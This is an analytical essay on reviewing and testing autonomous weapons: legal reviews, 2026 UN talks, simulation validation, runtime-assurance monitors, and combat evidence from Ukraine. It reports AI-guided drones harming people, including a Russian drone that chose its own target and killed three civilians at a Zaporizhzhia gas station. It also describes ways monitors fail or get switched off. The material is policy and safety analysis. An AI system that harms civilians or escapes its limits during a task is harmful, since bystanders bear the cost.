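A lawyer's approval of one version of a weapon doesn't cover every later version. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* says it is still unsettled how much change calls for another review. It warns developers that a single review at adoption will become a series over the weapon's life, at the pace of their software releases.

The UN draft would call for a review of changes with "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, wants to delete "significant" because states could interpret it too permissively. Deleting it seems too strict if every trivial correction would then require a full review, but the campaign's concern is reasonable for retrained neural networks, since developers often can't tell how significant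 a change is until they test the new version. A sensible compromise would be to send a new version to a lawyer whenever it makes a different target decision on recorded sensor data, although this test would miss changes that appear only in scenes nobody recorded.

A change of setting can matter as much as a change of software. If an army moves the desert munition to a wooded valley full of farms, most of the evidence no longer applies. The draft's clause on new reviews covers modifications to a weapon and doesn't mention new settings, although another clause calls for states to understand a weapon's effects "in different circumstances". The lawyer can address this by naming the permitted terrain in the original approval, so that using the weapon anywhere else requires a new approval.

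A weapon that keeps learning during a mission would be even harder to review, because it might no longer behave like the version the lawyer approved. The UN draft asks states to prevent real-time learning from significantly changing the mission parameters without human intervention.

### Practice in Britain, Australia and the United States

Britain and Australia are both parties to the protocol, but they have described their reviews somewhat differently. In a 2016 account of the British process, the Ministry of Defence said that military lawyers from all three services advise at several stages of procurement. They can therefore ask for a missing test while there is still time to run it.

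In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, Australia presented legal reviews as part of a wider "system of control" that includes testing, training, rules for each operation and evaluation afterward. A lawyer within such a system can approve a weapon with known weaknesses because other controls should compensate for them. That is reasonable, but the other controls then need testing too, preferably with tired operators and a poor radio link.

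The United States conducts the legal review of a weapon separately from the policy review under Directive 3000.09. Wood and Hamilton note that both reviews, and the military's own test and evaluation, rely on the same evidence. A weapon could therefore pass all three even if it had been tested only on an empty range.

Since 2023, government experts from several countries, including these three, have met to compare how they review autonomous weapons. Outsiders can compare the procedures, but they usually can't check what evidence persuaded the lawyers because governments rarely publish the reviews.

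### Reviewing a weapon during development

In *Winning by the Rules*, published in September 2026, Wood and Hamilton propose that the United States and its NATO allies place legal and operational advisers inside defense companies. The advisers would give advice when a company wanted it but could not block a design. Review would then run alongside development instead of starting when the weapon is almost ready.

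Wood and Hamilton's main reason is speed. Armed forces want to retrain fielded software on recent battlefield data, but testing and reviewing one version can take longer than building the next. If a late review finds a defect in one version, developers may have to redo every later version built on it. Wood and Hamilton reject simply cutting reviews, and they call their own proposal "no silver bullet".

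The proposal would probably help most with omissions that are easy to fix before testing starts. An adviser who sees the first test plan can ask for a few ambulances and buses, or insist that the log record rejected targets. Timing matters because after 60 firings the adviser can only ask the company to repeat them.

The companies that most need legal advice may be the least likely to ask for it. Advisers who spend years with a design team may also start to share its confidence in the weapon. A separate lawyer should therefore make the final decision, and that lawyer will need evidence from the setting where the weapon is meant to be used, even if the first adviser joined early.

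### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. The convention's expert group adopted a report by consensus on September 4, 2026, after three years of negotiation, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

States can still revise the report's working description of a lethal autonomous weapon. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Reviewers who followed this approach would ask for tests of a drone's autonomous mode even if its makers expected operators to approve every strike.

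Under the December 2025 draft, states "should" conduct legal reviews and test their weapons, including through realistic simulations. By the last day of the talks, the paragraph on legal reviews apparently used "must". Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that it understood such wording to reflect only each state's existing obligations.

Other passages became weaker. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of key safeguards. According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, the deletions included requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that people review the targets AI selects before a strike. A reviewer still has to ask whether a weapon can comply with the law, which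 is hard to answer if the weapon is unreliable. But the deleted words would have given lawyers a more direct reason to demand test data.

The treaty's review conference in November then had to decide what to do with the report. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But decisions require consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened the text through the night. Early on November 21, they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling whether it would be binding. The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should have legal force, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず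 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).

### Whether national reviews are enough

Critics have long argued that national reviews can't control autonomous weapons by themselves. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) reports that one speaker at a 2019 session called reviews necessary but not enough, because commanders would find it increasingly hard to understand a system and judge whether using it was lawful in a particular context. A lawyer can approve a weapon years before a commander has to decide whether to launch it at a particular village. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding agreement.

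National reviews also leave the decision to the government that wants the weapon. Two governments could look at the same 60 firings and reach opposite conclusions without either clearly breaking the law, because no rule specifies how much evidence is enough.

Russia says existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions and that states should choose their own methods of human control. The delegate added that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Austria's delegate answered that differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate wouldn't resolve the disagreements.

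Existing law already prohibits attacks on civilians, whoever or whatever selects the target, as Russia correctly says. But reviewers can't determine from that rule how many buses a weapon must correctly ignore before troops may use it near a town. A treaty could set minimum requirements for test evidence, or require someone outside the buying government to check it. But a treaty couldn't make testing in a crowded town safe, so states would need another way to learn how the weapon behaves there.

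## What simulation can add and how it is validated

Simulation lets testers fly a weapon over a crowded town without endangering anyone, but the results are useful only if the simulated town resembles a real one in the ways that affect the weapon's behavior.

### From a model to an approved simulation

A simulation of an autonomous weapon combines several models. A sensor model computes what the camera or radar would register, and a vehicle model computes how the weapon would move after each command. An environment model supplies the terrain, weather and traffic, and an opponent model simulates the enemy's actions. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends running the weapon's actual software inside the simulation where practical, so that engineers don't have to model its decisions too. It warns that testers may need to negotiate access to that software in the contract.

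Using the real software can make a simulation slow, because some decision software works properly only in real time. A million simulated sorties of 20 minutes each would then take one computer 38 years, or 1,000 computers two weeks.

A simulation must be verified, validated, and accredited before its output can replace live data in an operational test. Verification checks that the code does what its designers intended. Validation compares the simulation's output with the real world. Accreditation is official approval for a stated use. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) makes the operational test agency responsible for accreditation. The agency must set the acceptable error at the beginning, which makes it harder to relax the standard once the results are known.

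Suppose testers want to simulate how a loitering munition finds tanks in open desert. They choose a measure to compare between the simulation and live tests, such as the distance at which the software first recognizes a tank. They list the conditions they will vary and any others that could affect the results. Then they collect live data under matching conditions. They can't reuse the data engineers used to build the simulation, since the simulation would probably match it anyway. If the simulation passes, the agency can accredit it for this question in open desert, but that approval wouldn't cover a town at night.

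Even if a simulation matches the average result of live tests, it may not reproduce their variability. Suppose the real and simulated munitions both recognize tanks at an average distance of 2.1 km, but the standard deviation is 0.4 km for the real one and 0.1 km for the simulated one. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the real munition recognizes the tank only within 1.3 km on about one flight in 44. This practically never happens in the simulation, so testers would miss whatever goes wrong when the munition has so little time left. The guidebook therefore tells testers to compare variability as well as averages.

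### A real vehicle among simulated people

Live, virtual and constructive testing keeps part of the test in the physical world. The live part uses real vehicles and people. In the virtual part, real people operate simulated equipment, as a pilot does in a flight simulator. In the constructive part, both the people and the equipment are simulated.

For example, a real drone flies over an empty range while a computer tracks its position. The computer works out which simulated vehicles the drone's camera would see and sends them to the drone's software. When the drone turns toward one of them, the simulated driver speeds up and the computer updates the scene. If the software decides to attack, the log may record a strike on a simulated bus.

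Adding simulated people and vehicles to a live test restores much of what the range safety office removed, while the wind, engine and radio link remain real. Simulated civilians can wander into the search area, and a simulated target can escape into traffic. A person in a simulator can play an enemy commander who shoots back, which lets testers study escalation to the extent that this person behaves like a real enemy.

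How much such a test reveals about misidentification depends on where the simulated objects enter the software. If the computer sends a finished track, such as "bus, 900 meters ahead", it bypasses the recognition software. Testing recognition requires the computer to draw the bus into the camera image with the right heat, shadows and dust, and to do so quickly. If drawing each image takes a fifth of a second, a drone flying at 100 km/h will have moved 5.6 meters by the time the software receives it.

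The guidebook recommends starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the weapon matures. But in any combination, the live elements must still stay inside the test range, so a real drone chasing a simulated tank has to turn back if the tank drives off the range.

### Continuing a stopped run in simulation

Testers can continue the chase in a pure simulation from the moment the real run stopped. They load the weapon's position, speed, fuel and the internal state of its software. If the log doesn't include how long the weapon's clock had been running, the simulated weapon starts with its full time limit and may chase the target for too long, even if the real weapon would have stopped on time.

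Since nobody knows what the target would have done next, testers run many continuations with different target behavior. In the earlier example, they stopped four of 50 pursuits at a boundary 10 km from the start. If *r*ᵢ is the share of continuations of stopped run *i* that pass 20 km, the estimated share of all 50 pursuits that would have passed 20 km is

(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄) ÷ 50

Suppose the four shares are 2%, 3%, 5% and 90%. They add up to 1, so the estimate is 2%, whereas the live data alone were consistent with anything from 0% to 8%. The run with the 90% share deserves more attention than the overall estimate because something must have been different about it. Perhaps the rule that should have ended the chase had stopped working.

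Testers can check the method against the 46 finished pursuits by cutting each recording off partway, continuing it in simulation, and comparing the simulated ending with the real one. Good agreement would justify trusting continuations that stay within 10 km. It would be weaker evidence about what happens at 15 km, where the terrain may differ and only unusual pursuits are still going.

### Searching for rare failures

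Testers can also use simulation to search for failures. A search program starts with a harmless encounter and changes the lighting, the viewing angle or the load on a truck. It keeps the changes that raise the software's score for "tank", until the weapon attacks. The guidebook includes automated outlier search among its methods. Such a search might well find the earlier example of the water truck with pipes on its roof. But it wouldn't show how often the weapon would make this mistake in use, because the program searches specifically for unusual scenes.

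Importance sampling corrects for this. Testers simulate dangerous encounters more often than they would occur in real use, then give each one less weight in the result. If *f*(*x*) is the probability of encounter *x* in real use and *g*(*x*) is its probability in the simulation, the estimated failure rate after *N* simulated encounters is

(1 ÷ *N*) × Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) ÷ *g*(*x*ᵢ)

where the sum includes only the encounters that ended in a wrongful attack.

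In the water truck example, one vehicle in 200 is a water truck, and the weapon attacks one in ten of them and no other civilian vehicle, for an error rate of one in 2,000. If testers simulate 1,000 encounters with the normal mix of vehicles, they have a 61% chance of seeing no wrongful attacks. If they instead make half of the vehicles water trucks, the weapon attacks about 50 of the 500 trucks. Each attack has a weight of (1/200) ÷ (1/2), or 0.01, so the estimate is 50 × 0.01 ÷ 1,000, or one in 2,000. Testers would need about 105,000 encounters with the normal mix to get an equally precise estimate.

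The weights also make it easy to adjust the estimate for a different place. If water trucks make up one in 50 vehicles in the town where troops will use the weapon, testers can recalculate from the same 1,000 encounters and get an error rate of one in 500.

However, importance sampling can't reveal a failure that involves something missing from the simulation. It also doesn't correct for differences between simulated and real trucks. If the weapon attacks one in ten simulated water trucks but one in five real ones, the estimate will be half the true rate, however many encounters the testers simulate.

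### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 is a crewed fighter, but its testers faced a similar problem because open-air ranges lacked the modern enemy air defenses it would meet in a war. They used the Joint Simulation Environment, in which pilots fly simulated F-35s from realistic cockpits. The F-35 program office took over the simulation from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in 2015, and several delays followed. According to an earlier report by the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), validation involved comparing both the components and the whole simulation with F-35 flight data.

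DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* describes 64 simulated trials in September 2023. Eleven tested defense against enemy aircraft, 22 tested defense against cruise missiles, and the other 31 combined attacks on enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defenses. The F-35 executive committee had accredited the simulation "with limitations" on September 1, although 65 deficiencies remained, including some in the models of the F-35 and of enemy weapons. DOT&E reviewed the measures to compensate for these deficiencies and judged that the trials would be adequate. AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test agency, says the last missions finished on September 21.

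DOT&E's acting director wrote in the *Director's Introduction* that the simulation made an adequate test possible by allowing scenarios with dense enemy defenses. DOT&E doesn't run the F-35 program, so its opinion carries some weight. But its account of the trials includes the number of deficiencies and no figure for how closely the simulation matched the flight data. The evidence also came late. Manufacturers had already produced 628 F-35s for the US services by the end of September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

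The 2023 accreditation doesn't cover the F-35's newer software. Engineers began installing a matching aircraft model in the simulation in August 2024. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* says they plan to finish validating it in time for accreditation in early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Taking more than two years for one version would be far too slow for a drone with weekly updates.

Running the weapon's own software in the simulation can avoid some of this delay, because the models of terrain and weather remain valid when the software changes. But a retrained neural network may rely on details of the image that the old one ignored, so testers would have to repeat at least the comparison between simulated and real images.

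### AI pilots aboard the X-62A

In December 2022, four groups of developers in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program loaded AI agents that had learned to fight in simulation into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The agents flew the jet against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons, while a safety pilot was aboard. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without giving details.

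The X-62A made 21 test flights for the program between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). By the end it was dogfighting against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the team started with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

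Kohler's statement seems to conflict with Wallin's account of DARPA test pilots who shut the software down as soon as it did something novel. Both could be right, because Kohler's statement covers only the dogfights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, and some of those changes may have removed the behavior that alarmed the pilots.

The program's 21 flights can't count as trials of the same system, because an average of almost 5,000 lines of code changed per flight. They were better suited to finding where the simulation was wrong. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly the agents after training to check the difference between the simulator and live flight. The official added that the X-62A's safety system lets the team revise an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours.

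*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A dogfights lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and adversaries who don't cooperate. Tests in April 2026 partly addressed the lack of real sensors. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet over eight flights. The agent therefore had to cope with the flaws of real sensor data. Lockheed Martin mentions no airliners or other aircraft that the agent might have confused with the T-38.

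### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2026

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside fighters, so they have no safety pilot on board. In July 2026, one of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired an AIM-120 missile over the Mojave Desert. The Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says the jet fired at a "digital target". According to an Anduril executive quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), the jet's software received a target track, an operator told the jet to engage, and it fired.

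On November 30, the Air Force announced that General Atomics' YFQ-42A had fired the same type of missile from an internal weapons bay. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the target was again digital.

Both shots were real launches at simulated targets. They tested whether the jets could carry out an order to fire and release a missile safely. The missile had nothing in the sky to home in on, so any "hit" could only be calculated. The Ghost Bat, however, destroyed a physical target drone at Woomera. The aircraft did not have to decide for themselves what to attack in any of these tests, and the US Air Force says that a human operator will make every decision to release a weapon.

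An Air Force general said the July shot allowed the service to validate its digital models with real data. That is a sensible use of a live missile, but one launch can check the models under only one set of conditions. The Air Force has already ordered both jets into production and wants at least 500 by 2032, according to Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. In a war, a fleet of that size would encounter many conditions under which the models have never been checked.

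### Where the live data run out

Live data can validate a simulation only in conditions that the live tests included, and range safety measures exclude dangerous conditions. Suppose two simulations match data from 40 live flights over the desert, but in a simulated town, one predicts that the weapon will attack one bus in 10,000 and the other predicts one in 100. The flight data provide no reason to prefer either prediction.

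Learned software makes the problem worse because tiny differences can affect its decisions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons that testers have trouble generalizing from particular tests. A simulated street can look convincing to a person but have a texture or reflection that changes what the software does.

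When live data are missing, the Department of Defense simulation manual requires testers to discuss the simulation's limitations. The lack of live data may prevent accreditation in some cases, and the manual suggests several ways to reduce the problem.

One way to validate a simulation is to validate its parts separately. Testers can't put a burning bus next to a crowd, but they can burn an empty bus on a range, film a crowd at a festival and measure how the weapon's camera performs in smoke. Physical laws can predict some parts, such as the strength of a radar echo, but not which way a frightened crowd will run. An echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so engineers who have measured it at 10 km can predict that it will be 16 times weaker at 20 km.

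The combination can be wrong even when each part is nearly right. If four models each reproduce reality in 95% of cases and their errors are independent, all four are right in only about 81%. Smoke may also change how the crowd moves, which testing each separately would not show. The manual warns that separately accredited models may make incompatible assumptions, and it calls for validating the connections between the parts as well, though testers often can't stage the connections that matter most.

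Recordings from combat contain real smoke, wreckage and panic. The manual accepts combat as a source of live data, and DOT&E's acting director called data from theaters of operation crucial for keeping complex simulations valid. Engineers could run the recognition software on recorded and simulated streets to see whether it makes similar errors on both. They would need to know what each recorded object was, which may be impossible to determine after a strike. The recordings may also come from a different sensor, or from a war in which the enemy used different camouflage.

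Predicting live results in advance is a stronger check. The manual calls for a cycle in which engineers predict a result, test it live and then update the simulation. Suppose they make 20 predictions for a new kind of terrain, each with a range that should contain the true result 90% of the time. About 18 results should fall within their ranges. If only 11 do, the engineers are overconfident, since a well-calibrated simulation would do that badly in fewer than one in 10,000 such sets of predictions. The check is most informative when each test goes somewhat beyond the earlier ones, because it then shows how quickly the simulation becomes less accurate as conditions become less familiar. The range safety office still decides how far the tests can go.

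Finally, the manual requires reports to state both statistical error, which comes from chance and shrinks with more runs, and systematic error, which comes from the simulation being wrong and doesn't shrink with more runs. If a million simulated encounters produce 500 wrongful attacks, chance alone leaves an uncertainty of about 9% either way. If the simulated images could make such attacks twice as likely as they really are, or half as likely, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 4,000 to one in 1,000. Simulating 100 million encounters would leave that range almost unchanged.

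For conditions without live data, testers must partly use judgment to estimate the systematic error, and the manual allows rough estimates. Even a rough estimate can lower the failure bound. In the earlier calculation, a weapon with 3,000 clean trials had a bound of 2.1% if 2% of its use fell in unsampled conditions and it always failed in them. Suppose a simulation predicts that it fails 10% of the time in those conditions, and testers allow for the true rate being up to three times higher. If they can defend that allowance, the bound falls to about 0.7%. But if the simulation's last prediction for new terrain was off by a factor of five, they can hardly claim that it would be within a factor of three in a crowded town.

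## Fielding within tested limits and learning from combat use

If testers can't show that a weapon would behave safely in a crowded town, commanders can keep it out of such places. More generally, they can limit its use to places and targets like those on the test range. Testers then have much less to prove, but the limits have to still work in war, and troops have to leave them switched on.

### Runtime assurance step by step

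Runtime assurance enforces limits automatically. A simple monitor tracks a controller that is too complex for engineers to check thoroughly, and overrides the controller near a limit. Engineers can check the monitor itself thoroughly because it is simple.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while an instructor shouted over the radio. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

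In that case the complex controller was a person. In an autonomous weapon it would be software, perhaps a neural network. To keep a drone inside a geofence, the system would repeat four steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as continuing toward the target.
2. The monitor predicts where the command would take the drone, and whether a simple backup controller could still turn it around from there.
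3. If the backup could, a switch lets the command through. Otherwise it gives the backup control.
4. The backup flies a simple maneuver, such as a hard turn followed by circling.

The monitor has to act early because a drone can still be inside the boundary when it can no longer avoid crossing it. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. A drone flying at 108 km/h and banking at 45 degrees needs about 92 meters to stop moving toward the boundary. A half-second delay adds 15 meters, so the switch must happen at least 107 meters from the boundary. With a 72 km/h wind behind the drone, that distance rises to about 234 meters.

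Backups vary. The Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one based on the older 747, according to *Certified Control* (2021). In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a six-rotor drone's backup cuts the thrust and opens a parachute. A munition in its final dive may have no safe option left. If it dives at 50 meters per second and needs 100 meters of height to pull out, it cannot abort the attack in the last two seconds.

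The method works best for limits that engineers can express in numbers, such as area, altitude, time or shots fired. It should therefore help most with pursuit, and a cap on shots could slow an escalating exchange. It helps much less with misidentification, because a monitor that vetoes attacks on ambulances has to recognize ambulances, which is the same problem the complex software has.

### What a proof covers

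Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design meets a written specification. In model checking, a program examines every state of a finite model of the system. In theorem proving, engineers build a proof with the help of software. A proof covers cases that nobody thought to test, but only within the model.

| Part | What engineers may be able to prove | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
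| Complex controller | Often very little, if it is a large neural network | Whether it chooses the right target |
| Monitor | It flags every predicted path that crosses the boundary | Whether its position, wind and map data are correct |
| Switch | It always obeys the monitor within a set time | Whether the hardware still works after damage |
| Backup | It keeps the drone inside the boundary from any state in a defined region | What happens outside that region |

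Hobbs and colleagues warn that these guarantees no longer hold if the real system differs significantly from the model. If the proof assumes still air, the drone could come within 107 meters of the boundary before turning, and a 72 km/h tailwind would then carry it more than 100 meters past. Engineers can instead prove the claim for all winds up to a chosen speed, but the drone then has to turn back earlier, even on calm days.

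The proofs for the monitor, switch and backup assume nothing about the complex controller, so they remain valid when developers retrain it, as do clean trials of a separate geofence. But Hobbs and colleagues don't consider runtime assurance a substitute for some confidence in the complex controller itself.

### When one cause defeats both the controller and the monitor

Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error in 1 sortie in 100, and the monitor misses 1 error in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the chance that an error gets through on a given sortie is

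(1 ÷ 100) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 ÷ 100,000

Now suppose that both parts rely on satellite navigation, and the enemy's false signals defeat both in 1 sortie in 500. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The risk is then at least 1 in 500, or 200 times higher. Making the monitor ten times better at catching ordinary errors would barely change the total risk. The monitor is still worth having, because without it the risk would be at least 1 in 100.

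Giving the monitor its own source of position data would help more. For example, it could compare camera images with a map. If false signals then defeated both parts in only one of every 20 spoofed sorties, the common-cause risk would fall to 1 in 10,000. That is still ten times the figure for independent failures, and an enemy who finds that spoofing works will do it more often.

Testers would need about 300,000 sorties without a dangerous failure to confirm a risk of 1 in 100,000 directly. They can check the monitor with far fewer trials by feeding it deliberate errors. If it catches 3,000 out of 3,000, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 errors of that kind. To justify multiplying this miss rate by the error rate of the system it monitors, they also need runs in which one disturbance, such as spoofed navigation or a failing power supply, affects the monitor and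 the system at once.

Ukraine already limits the area in which AI controls its long-range drones. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that, according to the defense ministry, operators fly the drones to a designated target grid, where onboard AI takes over navigation and targeting. The ministry says it uses AI partly because jamming disrupts satellite navigation. Such jamming could also make the area limit less reliable.

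### What the limits cost in combat

A cautious monitor also stops attacks that would have gone well. Suppose the monitor in the example intervenes needlessly in 1 sortie in 20. Over 1,000 sorties, it would stop about ten dangerous errors and 50 attacks that needed no intervention. Five out of six interventions would look like malfunctions to the troops, and some units would want to switch the monitor off.

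Engineers can make some limits less crude. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a design that lets the complex controller leave the region where the backup is known to work if it first shows that this is safe.

Requiring a drone to turn back when it loses its radio link would reduce its effectiveness far more. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews, reports that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%, and that units often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Most of that gain would disappear if every jammed drone had to turn back. CSIS also found that people still made the decisions to engage, so the figures are a good argument for letting a drone finish an attack that a person has approved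 but a weak one for letting it choose the target.

There is still pressure to go beyond tested limits. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that commanders may come to see removing people from the decision as a practical necessity, without waiting for formal approval. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of humans, but Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that decision-makers were discussing looser rules with defense companies. If people are going to exceed a limit under pressure, it is better for them to use an override that records who used it and why than to quietly disconnect the monitor.

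### Widening the limits in stages

In staged fielding, a military first allows a weapon only in restricted areas, against a few types of target and under close supervision, then relaxes these limits as evidence accumulates. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends a similar approach called "task-based certification", which it compares to human operators earning qualifications one at a time. A weapon would not receive certification for any task where the evidence is insufficient.

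For example, an army might start with a munition that searches for tanks on open ground without civilians and strikes only with an operator's approval. The log contains every target the software proposed, including the ones the operator rejected. If operators reject six of 3,000 proposals as mistakes, the estimated error rate is 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07% to 0.44%. The army might then let the munition attack unless an operator objects. When the army moves the munition to farmland, it should require approval for each strike again, because otherwise it would be changing the terrain and the supervision at the same time.

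These estimates depend on operators noticing mistakes. If they catch only half, the true error rate is 0.4%. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report by Кузаков and Мартищенко on Ukrainian drone units, quotes praise for AI that spots a target a kilometer away when the operator may not see it. That is useful in a fight, but it leaves the operator unable to check the software's choice.

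Good results at one stage may also be a poor guide to performance at the next. The guidebook suggests plotting failures over time to predict future performance, but notes that most such models don't account for changes in the environment. A curve that shows steady improvement over desert therefore doesn't predict how the software will perform over farmland. The army could first fly the software over farmland on unarmed drones, much as testers could fly it over a town, but this wouldn't show how a live weapon would pursue a target there.

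### Autonomous targeting in Ukraine

The guidebook calls for testing to continue after fielding because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the worst failures are very rare. Combat could in principle provide far more trials than any test range, under conditions no range can stage.

Ukraine launched more than 10,000 American-made Hornet loitering munitions in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting, according to a defense source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). More than 5,000 AI-guided strikes without an error would put the error rate below about 1 in 1,700 at 95% confidence. But the source gave only the number of launches, with no count of errors. It is also unclear how often the software chose the target rather than steering toward one a person had picked.

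AI guidance reached short-range quadcopters on a large scale in 2025 and fixed-wing strike drones in 2026, according to the website Trench Art. A combined combat record would therefore mix quite different weapons. Ukraine has also used small drone swarms, though Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* says that people approved the strikes and that early missions overloaded the drones' networks.

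There is much less evidence about weapons that choose targets on their own. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said in June 2026 that ten drones had cut their links near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without human approval. Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this. It also says that under current US practice, people made the final decision in AI-assisted targeting during the Iran war, so experience there adds little evidence about such weapons.

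The best-documented case is Russian. On July 6, 2026, a small Molniya drone flew to a gas station in Zaporizhzhia that its operators had selected. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that near the station, the drone chose its own exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall on the way and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer with terrain images and code showing what the software had learned to attack. A Ukrainian drone expert said the software's developers had trained it in virtual reality.

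The label "fully autonomous" in Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) is arguably too strong, since people had picked the gas station. But the software apparently chose what to hit there, a choice that a semi-autonomous weapon would leave to an operator. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a building, an ordinary fault that testers could have looked for on a cleared range with a wall and no people.

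### What combat records leave out

Developers seldom learn from combat what was really at the point of impact. A drone without a link sends back no video, and the explosion may destroy its memory. In Zaporizhzhia, the victims' side, Ukraine, recovered the wreckage and may well have learned more about the failure than the drone's developers did.

Suppose an army launches 6,000 autonomous munitions, learns what 2,000 of them hit, and finds 20 wrongful attacks. The error rate among the known cases is 1%. The overall rate could be anywhere from 0.33%, if none of the other 4,000 made a wrongful attack, to 67%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but the army needs some reason to choose a figure in between.

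It is risky to assume that the unknown cases resemble the known ones, because the drones that keep their links probably have easier missions. If 60 of 100 drones kept their links and made three errors, while the other 40 lost them and made eight, the army would record an error rate of 5% when the true rate was 11%. This is survivorship bias, and collecting more video from the drones that stay in contact doesn't reduce it.

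Units also have little reason to report their own mistakes, and some will never find out about them. Troops notice when a network overloads or a drone misses a tank because they suffer the consequences, but other people suffer when a drone hits a family car ten kilometers behind enemy lines. Combat use may therefore make a weapon better at hitting targets without making it better at sparing civilians. CSIS says Ukrainian forces expect hits within a "reasonable radius" of the target, so a successful strike could still damage the house next door.

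Enemy adaptation also makes old results less relevant. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses why jamming may stop working against AI-guided drones and what dummy targets can do instead. If a drone attacks 90% of the tanks and 60% of the dummies it sees, and the enemy sets out three dummies for every tank, two-thirds of its attacks will be on dummies. Results from last month, before the dummies appeared, would not show this problem. CSIS reports that recognition software needs continual updates with battlefield data for this reason.

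### Who bears the risk of a first use

People near a weapon on a test range know about the trial, and a safety office can cancel it. The people at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia had neither protection. Ukrainian air defense officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing autonomous drones there on civilian objects such as fuel pumps, as well as on recruitment centers. People chose to send an experimental weapon to the gas station, regardless of any errors its software made.

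A military under attack has a stronger case for fielding weapons faster, because its own soldiers may die while it waits. But that doesn't determine who should be near a weapon while the military learns how it behaves.

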